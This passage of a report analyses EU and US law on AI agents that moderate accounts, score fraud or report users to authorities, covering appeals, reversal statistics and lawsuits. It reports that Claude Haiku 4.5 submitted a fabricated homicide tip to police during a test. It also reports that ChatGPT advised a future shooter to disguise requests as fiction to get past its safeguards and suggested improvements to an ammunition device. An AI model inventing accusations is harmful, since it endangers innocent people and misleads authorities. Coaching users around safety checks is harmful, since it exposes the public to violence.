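Neither argument implies that companies should remove the reviewers. Even hurried people catch glaring mistakes, and it would be reckless to let an agent report someone to the police without anyone reading the conversation. Green's criticism applies mainly to oversight that nobody has tested. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists, which can establish that a reviewer exists, with experiments on whether the reviewer improves decisions. The experiments take more expertise and money, but only they would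 address Green's criticism. Reed and colleagues hold that a regulated company must prevent rubber-stamping through training and organisation, so a tired reviewer's approval should not excuse her employer.

### What EU law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Closing the phone seller's account would probably qualify, because she lives off her sales, while hiding one comment probably would not. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest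 the decision. The DSA also bars platforms from deciding complaints by automated means alone.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023, when Uber drivers challenged the closure of their accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic.

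The EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score for how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

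The same reasoning could cover a company that sells a monitoring agent's fraud scores to banks. If a bank's staff nearly always block the customers whom the agent scores as suspicious, the score may count as the decision even though a person carried it out. The company would then have duties to the customer as well.

The court did not define "strongly", and Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that EU law does too little to specify the quality of human oversight. The share of scores that staff accept is a poor measure of oversight, because staff who accept 99% of an agent's scores may be rubber-stamping them or may be checking carefully and finding that the agent is usually right. The bank could find out which by planting wrong scores in the queue and counting how many its staff reject.

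## Notice and appeal for people the agent acts against

Nobody reviewed the phone seller's case before the agent closed her account, so an appeal is her first chance to show anyone her repair receipts. If she lives in the EU, the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives her three places to appeal. The DSA covers online services, so it would not help the tenant whose bank stopped the rent payment.

### The route under EU law

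A user whose account is closed must first get notice, in the form of a statement of reasons, because she can't contest a decision she doesn't know about. She then has at least six months to complain to the platform under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act. The platform has to reverse the closure if her complaint shows that it was unjustified. Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can complain too.

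Article 20(6) requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints and forbids platforms to make them solely by automated means. A platform may therefore close her account with no human involved, but it may not reject her complaint that way. The article does not specify how much the staff must do, so a platform might argue that one employee "supervises" software that rejects thousands of complaints a day. In *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, Arimont (2026), a member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission how it enforces the ban on solely automated decisions.

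Under Article 21, the seller can also go to an independent dispute body that a national regulator has certified. She doesn't have to complain to the platform first, and she can go to court at any stage.

| Where she appeals | Who decides | What she pays | Time limit | Does the result bind the platform? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal complaint (Article 20) | The platform | Nothing | None fixed, but the platform must be "timely" | Yes |
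| Independent dispute body (Article 21) | A certified outside body | Nothing at present | 90 days, or 180 for very complex disputes | No, but the platform must engage in good faith |
| Court | A judge | Court and lawyers' fees | Depends on the court | Yes |

The internal complaint should be the quickest of the three, but it can be slow. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, tested how large platforms handle reports and complaints. According to Arimont's summary, proceedings often went more than 90 or even 180 days without a decision. A seller who lives off her sales may lose her business before the platform decides, even if it decides in her favour.

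### What a reversal rate measures

Platforms reverse a large share of the decisions that users contest. They had reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions by February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The rate was higher in the second half of 2025, when the largest platforms fully or partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints, according to Maynard's tally of their own reports in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but reported no outcomes.

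Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the DSA offers to a self-graded error rate. But people appeal more often when they think the platform was wrong, so appealed decisions aren't a representative sample of all decisions. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts and 100 of the removals are wrong. If half of the 100 wronged users appeal, and 5% of the other 900 do, the platform receives 50 justified appeals and 45 unjustified ones. If it decides every appeal correctly, it reverses 53% of the appealed removals, although only 10% of all removals were wrong.

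If $e$ is the share of removals that are wrong, $a_w$ the share of wronged users who appeal and $a_r$ the share of rightly sanctioned users who appeal, a perfect appeal system has a reversal rate of

$$\frac{e\,a_w}{e\,a_w + (1-e)\,a_r}$$

The table keeps the same 100 wrong removals and changes only who appeals or how well the platform hears them.

| Who appeals, and how well the platform decides | Appeals | Reversals | Reversal rate |
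|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of wronged users and 5% of the others, all decided correctly | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| 10% of wronged users and 5% of the others, all decided correctly | 55 | 10 | 18% |
| 50% of wronged users and 20% of the others, all decided correctly | 230 | 50 | 22% |
| 50% of wronged users and 5% of the others, but reviewers correct only half of the mistakes and overturn 5% of the right removals | 95 | 27 | 29% |

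A platform can thus lower its reversal rate by making it harder to appeal or by handling appeals badly. HateAid's main finding was that the success rate of its internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. This could mean that platforms made better first decisions or that they handled complaints worse. Worse handling seems more likely, because 43% of the content that HateAid reported as illegal stayed online after it had tried every available remedy.

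Comparisons between platforms are even less reliable. In Maynard's figures, the online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5% of contested decisions and YouTube 9.6%. A marketplace that blocks a listing because a safety certificate is missing, then restores it when the seller sends the certificate, has reversed a decision that was right at the time. Platforms may also stop processing complaints from people who keep filing "manifestly unfounded" ones. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million such suspensions in six months, so its reversal rate depends partly on whose complaints it refuses to process.

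The number of reversals is more useful than the rate. If every reversal in the first row of the table was justified, at least 50 of the 1,000 removals were wrong. Estimating how many more were wrong would require a random sample that included uncontested removals.

### What the independent bodies decide

Users take very few disputes to independent bodies. Maynard counted 14,989 submissions in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. The bodies decided 7,770 disputes, 85.5% of them against the platform. For the first half of the year, the Commission had reported that platforms lost 52% of closed cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It is more likely that users began to win many more cases by default than that platforms' moderation got that much worse in six months.

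Appeals Centre Europe, a body in Dublin, publishes figures that separate these cases. It asks the platform for the disputed content and, if nothing arrives within 30 days, may decide for the user without seeing it. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026:

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewers saw the content and overturned the platform's decision | 1,714 |
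| Reviewers saw the content and upheld the platform's decision | 1,193 |
| Default decision for the user | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of all these decisions, but only 59% of those in which someone looked at the content. A default decision shows that the platform failed to cooperate, not whether the removal was right.

Even the 59% figure is of little use to the phone seller, because most of the cases it covers concerned posts that platforms had left up. The Centre overturned 63% of decisions to leave posts up, 52% of removals, and about 35% of account suspensions such as hers. The 35% comes from fewer than 150 cases, and platforms may have sent the Centre mainly the cases they expected to win.

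The Centre's next report, from November 2026, covers October 2025 to September 2026, so it overlaps with the earlier one by six months. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) states that disputes rose to 43,000 and that the Centre overturned 74% of the decisions in which it saw the content. The announcement does not give the number of default decisions. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) adds that the Centre initially judged more than 19,600 disputes eligible and saw the content in nearly 5,000 decisions.

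The rise from 59% to 74% does not show that platforms became less accurate. Scams explain a little of the rise. More than 1,000 of the decisions were about reported scams that platforms had left online, and the Centre found violations in 86% of them. Without those cases, the overall figure would be roughly 71%. Better-chosen complaints may explain more. Hughes (2026), in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, reports that three campaigning organisations had submitted over 1,000 disputes about harmful posts by spring 2026. When the Centre reviewed these posts, it overturned 68% of the platforms' decisions. Hughes runs the Centre and was previously founding director of the Oversight Board. The Centre began with a grant from the trust behind that board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act...*.

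### Why closed accounts rarely get a review

By March 2026, users had sent the Centre more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. The Centre asks platforms for the last post that supposedly broke the rules, but they had supplied the content for fewer than 150 of these disputes. Platforms often replied that they could not find the post or sent something of little use, such as the user's profile text.

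Obstruction may not be the only reason, because when an agent closes an account over a pattern, no single post may have caused the closure. The phone seller's agent compared prices across 14 listings, and Meta says it suspended No Kings over a burst of requests. In such cases, a dispute body needs the agent's record of the investigation, which it will not get by asking for the last post.

But this can't excuse the worst figures. Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested in the year to September 2026. YouTube, which Google owns, had argued in 2025 that the Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, Black Belt News Network reported. That is a reason to agree on safeguards, but Google was still sending almost nothing a year later.

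The Centre also does not accept disputes about child sexual abuse material, which is among the most serious accusations. A parent whose holiday photo an agent mistook for abuse would have to find another dispute body or go to court.

Users who win a dispute often don't get what they wanted either. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues (2026) give figures for User Rights, the Berlin dispute body where some of them work. In 2025, TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's decision in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's matched in about 13%. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and less than 7% of Meta cases. If the phone seller had lost a Facebook account, she would probably have won a default decision but not got her account back.

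These bodies are weak forums by Bovens's definition, since they can question and judge a platform but cannot impose consequences. Hughes replies that their decisions still reveal patterns, and that the DSA lists implementing those decisions as one way large platforms can reduce the risks they create. This may help a regulator, but the seller gets more from the early stage of the procedure. At User Rights, 35.8% of completed cases ended when the platform reconsidered at the outset and granted the user's request. Eder and colleagues also point out that a well-reasoned decision may encourage a user to go to court, where a ruling would bind the platform.

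### Who should pay for an outside appeal

Eleven certified out-of-court dispute bodies were operating in the EU by September 2026. All were free for users and charged the platform regardless of who won. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) argue in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* that this fee model rewards quantity over quality.

Under the Commission's first draft of the DSA, a user would have paid a fee to complain, and the platform would have refunded it and paid the dispute body only if the user won. The idea came from a laboratory experiment by Fiala and Husovec, in which a binding procedure with such fees made platforms' decisions more accurate. Legislators then made the procedure non-binding, because critics feared a private court system, and reduced the user's fee to an optional, nominal one. Competition pushed dispute bodies to drop even that fee,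 because users choose the body and have no reason to pick one that charges. Appeals Centre Europe announced a five-euro fee but never collected it, and Hungary's body dropped its fee of about ten euros in March 2026.

Under the draft, a platform that decided correctly would have paid nothing. Now it pays for the dispute whether it was right or wrong, so accuracy saves it money only by reducing the number of disputes. A dispute body that earns money from each case also has some reason to please the people who bring them. Sullivan heads an industry partnership whose working group on these disputes is made up of platforms, which pay the bills, but that doesn't affect whether the argument about incentives is sound.

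A refundable fee would have drawbacks too. The seller, who has receipts, would probably risk ten euros, but a student who lost one comment probably wouldn't. A fee also wouldn't deter hopeless complaints while platforms withhold the content, because default decisions favor the user, who would get the fee back. It would make more sense to get platforms to send the evidence first and then test whether a small fee improves the mix of cases. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists fees, the exchange of information and the carrying out of decisions among five problem areas.

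### Meta's account bans

On 4 June 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on its first case about a disabled account. An Instagram user with 70,000 followers had threatened a journalist, once by posting her picture with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed with the ban but had "due process concerns" about how Meta disables accounts, according to Engadget's *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*.

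More than 750 people and groups sent comments. Many wrote that they could not appeal or never received an explanation, and that their appeals seemed to involve no human. Only people with a grievance are likely to comment, so the comments show that such complaints are common but not what share of appeals go wrong. The Board suggested that Meta let users explain themselves in writing and tell them when it has used AI to penalise their account. It treated the case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations.

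It also found that Instagram has few penalties between a warning and a ban. Facebook can suspend a user temporarily, while one of Instagram's main intermediate penalties is a block on livestreaming, which accounts with fewer than 1,000 followers can't do anyway. An agent that can choose only mild or extreme penalties will make more extreme mistakes. The lack of intermediate penalties also harms victims. Arab News' *Meta 'supreme court' calls for clear rules on account bans* (2026) reports the Board's argument that Meta could have protected the journalist and given the user a chance to change his behaviour if it had acted sooner.

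Facebook and Instagram users, at least in the EU, will soon be able to explain their appeals in writing. In October 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that people appealing on the two platforms could neither say why they disagreed nor supply evidence. On 30 November 2026, it made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. Meta must add a text box to its appeals and accept up to three files, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports.

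For someone like the phone seller, being able to attach files matters more than the text box, because her case depends entirely on receipts that the old form had no place for. If the Commission's preliminary view was right, Meta also decided the appeals behind its past reversal figures without hearing the user's side.

The commitments do not settle what happens to the files. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the head of Repro Uncensored wants Meta to explain who will examine the evidence and what part automation will play, and wants the Commission to press for deadlines for lifting wrongful bans. The article also reports the Commission's statement that closing the case does not mean it has found Meta compliant.

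*Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) describes two German cases that show why such details matter. Meta took down the Facebook account of Fran Soza Martínez, a journalist in Berlin, along with the linked Instagram accounts of his podcast and an equipment rental service for queer artists. When he clicked the link to appeal, he saw a message that Meta was reviewing his documents, though he had not submitted any. The founder of PRAZZLE Arts, an artists' platform run from Hamburg, paid for Meta's subscription service to reach a human, but she reached one only once, and that person couldn't help.

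### Should a second AI hear the appeal?

Meta promised in March that humans would keep a key role in appeals over disabled accounts. It did not answer when Ströbele Romero asked whether a human always reviews such an appeal, and how an appeal could work if the system that imposed the ban also judged it.

The public evidence that software already decides these appeals is mainly users' impressions. Response times would be better evidence. If a user attaches three documents and receives a rejection two minutes later, probably nobody read them. But a person can judge an appeal about a single comment in a minute, and a rejection after three weeks may only mean the appeal waited in a queue. The DSA makes platforms publish the median time they take to decide complaints, which can hide a large number of instant rejections. Publishing the full range of times, separately for accounts and posts, would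 show much more.

There are good reasons to use AI to decide appeals. A second system could check the phone seller's receipts and reopen her account within seconds, whereas Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average in the year to March 2026. It would also review the thousandth complaint of the day as thoroughly as the first.

The number of complaints is a weaker argument against human review than it seems. Maynard's figures include 45.3 million complaints, or about 246,000 a day. If each complaint took five minutes and each reviewer worked six productive hours, all those platforms together would need about 3,400 reviewers a day. Some of the richest companies in the world can afford that, although more people would complain if they expected a fair hearing.

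The main objection to AI appeals is that the second system may repeat the first one's mistake. In the earlier example, the agent closed the seller's account in 90 of 100 identical runs, so an appeal to the same agent with no new evidence would fail nine times out of ten. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a model from another developer might well share the mistake. Changing the second system's input would probably help more than changing the model. The platform could hide the first agent's reasoning, provide the seller's explanation and receipts, and instruct the second system to look for an innocent explanation.

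Human reviewers are not fully independent either, especially if their screen shows the agent's verdict. But a reviewer who sees appeals from five repair businesses in a week can tell a manager that the rule about low prices is wrong, and a court can later ask her why she rejected an appeal. Automated appeals are also easier to attack. A scammer can generate fake receipts and submit them under hundreds of accounts until the system accepts one.

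A sensible compromise is to let AI grant appeals but require a person to read the case before rejecting one. In the example of 1,000 removals, an accurate system would grant 50 of the 95 appeals at once and leave 45 for people. The risk is that it would also let some scammers back in. Article 20(6) probably doesn't allow this, since it covers every decision on a complaint, including those that users win. A buyer who had reported a seller might object to AI restoring her account, even though the seller probably wouldn't.

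When someone appeals an account closure, having a person read the appeal before it is rejected is worth the cost. For a hidden comment, it would probably serve users well enough to have a different model decide the appeal and people check a random sample of its decisions, but EU law does not distinguish between the two cases.

### No comparable right in the United States

The Commission describes the DSA's right to challenge moderation as the first in the world. No US federal law gives users an equivalent right. Angie Nixon could appeal her suspension because Meta chose to allow it. If Meta had refused, she could have tried the Oversight Board, which picks its own cases, or a lawsuit.

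InternetUA's *Ваш акаунт в Instagram можуть заблокувати без пояснень* (2026) relays, at third hand, New York Times reporting that Meta blocked a page for English learners with almost a million followers over alleged fraud, along with a Juneteenth project with more than 500,000. Meta identified no offending post in either case and rejected the appeals with no possibility of further review.

A 2021 Texas law requires the largest platforms to explain removals and to decide appeals within 14 business days. Industry groups sued, arguing that the law violates platforms' freedom of speech. In 2024, the US Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts and told them to ask whether the duty to explain each removal unduly burdens the platforms' expression. A platform that removes millions of posts might choose to moderate less to avoid having to explain each removal.

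The two systems differ less in practice than in law, at least for closed accounts on Meta's platforms. The EU's independent bodies would have been too slow for Nixon if Meta had not restored her page. Appeals Centre Europe takes 65 days on average, so a decision on her 27 October suspension would have come on 31 December, eight weeks after the election.

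## When a wrong flag or a missed danger gives someone a legal claim

Suppose the phone seller wins her appeal after 65 days, by which time most of her customers buy elsewhere. The decision reopens her account but doesn't compensate her for lost sales, so she would have to sue for that money. Besides the agent's mistake, she would have to prove that the platform broke a law or a promise, that this caused her loss, and that no immunity protects the platform. Victims of an attacker whom an agent failed to report must prove the same things, which is usually harder because someone other than the platform committed the violence.

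### Wrongful removal in the United States

In the US, the seller would probably lose. Her first obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from most claims about what other people post. Section 230(c)(1) bars courts from treating a service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It most obviously blocks defamation suits over posts that stay up, but many courts also apply it to removals. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a federal appeals court counted the decision to withdraw content as part of publishing, so a suit over a removal treats the service as a publisher.

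Section 230(c)(2) separately protects a service that restricts material "in good faith" because it considers the material obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". The seller could contest good faith, for instance by showing that the platform wanted to favour its own phone shop. But a platform that relies on (c)(1) usually doesn't have to prove good faith. Neither provision requires a human to have made the decision.

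Her second obstacle is freedom of speech. The First Amendment restrains the government, so a user can't invoke it against a private company. The conservative media organisation PragerU tried to use it against YouTube and lost in 2020. Platforms, however, can invoke it in their own defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), most of the Supreme Court's justices treated selecting and arranging posts as a platform's own expression, and the Court sent the case over the Texas moderation law back to the lower courts.

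Justice Barrett agreed but asked what happens when a platform tells an AI tool simply to remove "hateful" content. If the model determines what counts as hateful, perhaps no human with speech rights has made an expressive choice. A platform probably has a stronger claim to speech protection if it gives its agent a detailed policy, which expresses the platform's views, than if it leaves the model to determine what is hateful.

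Contract law looks more promising for the seller, because it can hold the platform to its own promises. Cecilia Barnes sued Yahoo after her former boyfriend posted fake profiles of her with nude photos. She said a Yahoo employee had promised to remove them. The appeals court rejected her negligence claim but let her pursue the claim that Yahoo had broken its promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the same court allowed contract claims over scam adverts on similar grounds.

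Contract claims are difficult because platforms write the contracts. When the writer Meghan Murphy sued Twitter for banning her, a California appeals court ruled against her in 2021, partly because Twitter's terms let it close accounts for any reason or none. Facebook's terms have for years capped the company's liability at $100 or the amount the user paid it in the previous 12 months, whichever is more. If the cap is valid, a business that spent $3,000 on adverts in that period and lost $25,000 in sales can recover at most $3,000.

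*A Man and His Muse AI Agent Sue Meta* (Koebler, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Joe Thomas, a South Carolina businessman who sells epoxy countertops. Thomas gave Meta's Muse agent access to his company's Facebook pages, and Meta's moderation system mistook the agent for a hacker and disabled his accounts for about a week. He finds his customers through Facebook adverts and says new enquiries stopped. He claims to have lost at least $25,000 worth of work and is asking for $75,000, the most he could claim without giving an out-of-state company like Meta grounds to move the case to federal court. Bot Mutiny's *South Carolina Man Sues Meta After Facebook Pages Were Disabled* (2026) gives the filing date as 16 November.

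Section 230 applies less clearly to this case than to most, because Meta suspected a break-in and did not object to anything Thomas had posted. But courts have often treated account closures as publishing decisions too. Thomas might do better to claim that Meta offered an agent that could run his business, then locked the business out for using it. That claim concerns the product and not anyone's posts, but he would need to find a promise that connecting Muse to his pages was safe.

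His agent wrote to members of Congress, the FBI and journalists, and faxed the White House, according to Thomas. After a senator's office stepped in, a person at Meta contacted him and he soon got his accounts back. That was far quicker than any court could have been, but most people can't count on this remedy.

Fortune (2025) reports that Mark S. Zuckerberg, a bankruptcy lawyer in Indiana, sued Meta for breach of contract in 2025. He said Meta had disabled his accounts nine times in eight years for supposedly impersonating its chief executive, while still taking payment for his firm's adverts. This is an ordinary commercial complaint that he paid for a service and did not receive it, and the repetition would make it hard for Meta to blame bad luck.

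A platform that risked a trial over every removal would probably leave harassment and scams online, which is a serious argument for immunity. But under total immunity, a wrongful closure costs the platform almost nothing, so it has little financial reason to prevent the next one. Allowing claims only for closed business accounts, and only for provable losses, would give platforms that reason while keeping nearly all moderation decisions immune.

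### Wrongful removal in the European Union

European users have better prospects, starting with contract law, because courts there can strike out unfair standard terms. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that Facebook may forbid legal posts, but its terms must commit it to a fair procedure for deleting posts and blocking accounts. Facebook had to tell users about a deletion at least afterwards and about a planned block beforehand, give reasons, and let them respond. Because its terms did not say so, the court ordered it to restore the deleted posts. In 2024, an Amsterdam court held that X had broken its contract with a paying user, Danny Mekić, when its software made his account hard to find.

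Article 54 of the DSA adds a right to compensation for loss that a service causes by breaching the Act. The Act requires platforms to apply their terms diligently and proportionately, give reasons and handle complaints promptly. It doesn't forbid mistakes, so a user has to show that a failure in one of those duties caused her loss.

Suppose the phone seller normally earns €100 a day and her account stays closed for 65 days. If the platform was careless when it closed the account, she can claim all €6,500. If the closure was an honest mistake, but the platform should have decided her complaint within 15 days, she can claim only for the other 50 days, or €5,000. If its only breach was a vague statement of reasons that delayed nothing, she can claim nothing. She therefore needs the record of her case, because the missing price search for repaired phones is her best evidence of carelessness.

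Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by unlawful handling of their personal data. It applies to banks as well as platforms, so the tenant with the stopped rent payment could use it. The EU Court of Justice held in 2023 that the claimant must prove actual damage, but the damage need not be serious. A company escapes liability only if it proves it was in no way responsible for the event that caused the damage.

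The most obvious breach for a monitoring agent is a decision that violates Article 22, which restricts significant decisions made without real human involvement. Awards for distress can be tiny, though. In a 2024 case about leaked Facebook data, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 for the mere loss of control over the data. The tenant's claim for his lost flat would be worth much more, but EU sanctions rules generally protect a bank that freezes money in good faith unless it was negligent. He would have to argue that a careful bank would have checked the landlord's date of birth before acting on a name.

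### False reports to the authorities

In June 2025, Meta disabled the accounts of Ching Tan, who runs a small business near Detroit and posts pictures of flowers and weddings. Meta cited "child sexual exploitation", according to ClickOnDetroit's *She spent 17 years building Oakland County business* (2025). The false accusation was serious, but it may not have been defamation. A defamation claim generally requires a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, some fault by whoever made it, and communication to a third party. If Meta told only Tan, it did not meet the third-party requirement.

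A report to the authorities does reach a third party, but the law gives many reporters special protection. US platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material when they know about it. In return, nobody can sue them over the report unless they acted maliciously, engaged in intentional misconduct or were reckless in certain ways. In 2022, The New York Times described how Google flagged a San Francisco father over photos a nurse had requested of his toddler's infection. The police investigated and found no crime, but Google refused to restore his account. He considered suing but decided it wasn't worth the $7,000 he thought it might cost.

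US federal law similarly shields banks from liability to customers for reporting suspected money laundering, though appeals courts have disagreed about whether the bank must have acted in good faith. The shield may not cover the bank's other actions, such as holding the payment. In London, Jayesh Shah sued HSBC for more than $300 million after it delayed his transfers while it reported its suspicions. HSBC won in 2012, but it had to prove that an employee had actually suspected money laundering.

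That requirement is hard to apply to an agent that investigates a payment and files the report alone, since there may be no employee who suspected anything. Good faith, malice and recklessness are also hard to apply, because they concern what a person knew or intended. A court could instead ask what the deployer knew about its agent. If a bank learns that 40% of its agent's reports result from confusing names and changes nothing, it is acting recklessly even though nobody there has read the report in question. This test would preserve the purpose of the protection, which is to stop people from keeping quiet about crimes for fear of a lawsuit.

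A general legal privilege, rather than a special statute, usually protects someone who reports a possible attack to the police. In many US states, they lose the privilege if they lie or disregard serious doubts. Defamation law might not help someone in the Brazilian farmer's position anyway, because a report that accurately quotes what a user typed isn't false, even if the user meant nothing by it. His lawyer's complaint that investigators never received ChatGPT's replies is more promising, because leaving out half a conversation can create a false impression.

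A model can also make up a report. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model was inventing and performing example tasks on random webpages as part of an Anthropic test, not monitoring anyone. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's claim to have seen "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not told it to avoid filling in forms.

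The website's system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Police first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later, and called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the impact of this and similar incidents as minimal.

The quoted tip names nobody, so nobody could sue for defamation. Criminal law doesn't fit either. In Pennsylvania, a person commits an offence by pretending to give the police information about a crime while knowing they have none. A person who typed the same words would probably be guilty, but no person at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

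If the model had named a neighbour and detectives had searched his home, he would have a much better case. Section 230 probably wouldn't protect Anthropic, because the model wrote the accusation itself rather than passing on someone else's words. The company also doesn't fit the special protections for platforms and banks, which cover reports of things they found. The neighbour would still have to prove fault, most plausibly that Anthropic was negligent in letting a model use live websites without forbidding it to submit forms. This leaves open how much of the damages a separate deployer would have to pay.

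### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account the previous June, but she had opened another, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

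Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's monitoring flagged her descriptions of gun violence, and that staff debated alerting the police and decided not to. The disputed decision was therefore made by people.

Who decided not to contact the police is also in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders overruled them. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. Both accounts could be true if some employees wanted to call the police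 about a case that fell short of that threshold. Altman has since written to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted law enforcement.

Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that families of the Tumbler Ridge victims had already filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in federal court in Northern California when 30 more plaintiffs, including students and school staff, joined them at the start of September. The new plaintiffs allege that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September, seeking money for costs such as mental health care and a replacement school, and a court order changing how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

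OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the cases on two grounds. In September it argued that they belong in British Columbia, because the witnesses and records are there and the shooting involves the province's laws and institutions (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). That argument is reasonable, although moving the cases would probably also save OpenAI money, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. OpenAI also argues that it had no legal duty to warn anyone. The unredacted version of that motion became public on 7 December, weeks after OpenAI filed it, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). No ruling on either ground had appeared by then.

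The plaintiffs have won one preliminary dispute. OpenAI wanted to keep the attacker's conversations secret, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and the US Stored Communications Act, which limits the disclosure of users' messages. On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three reasons. She ordered the release of court papers quoting the conversations, with weapons instructions and some references to third parties removed. The parties were still negotiating over the full logs. The judge also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, AI companies will find it harder to withhold such records.

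### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

American and Canadian law start from the rule that nobody has to protect a stranger from a third person. Someone who overhears a murder plot on a train and says nothing has usually done nothing unlawful. Legislators have mostly chosen not to make online services an exception. Article 8 of the DSA rules out any general obligation to monitor users, and the US law on child abuse reports doesn't require platforms to search for the material.

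Part of the plaintiffs' case avoids this rule because it concerns what ChatGPT did, not what OpenAI failed to do. According to CP24's summary of articles in the magazine Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present shooting scenarios as fiction to get around its safeguards, and suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively and says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those totals count in OpenAI's favour, but ChatGPT could still have given the advice that Mother Jones reported.

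To win on the failure to warn alone, the plaintiffs need an exception. Under one exception, for voluntary undertakings, a person who had no duty to help but starts helping must do it with reasonable care. A lifeguard who volunteers at a beach can't leave while swimmers are relying on her. OpenAI had no duty to scan conversations for planned violence, but it chose to.

But American courts usually also require that the carelessness increased the danger, that someone relied on the help, or that the volunteer took over a duty that another party owed to the victim. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge seems to have relied on OpenAI's monitoring, and OpenAI did not take over the job of the local police. Its silence also did not leave the town in more danger than if it had never looked. The plaintiffs have only a weak argument that banning the account without telling anyone made matters worse. Van Rootselaar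 did open another account, but without the ban she would have kept the first one.

The other exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a student, Prosenjit Poddar, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976, California's Supreme Court held that a therapist must take reasonable care to protect a person if the therapist recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient seriously threatens that person.

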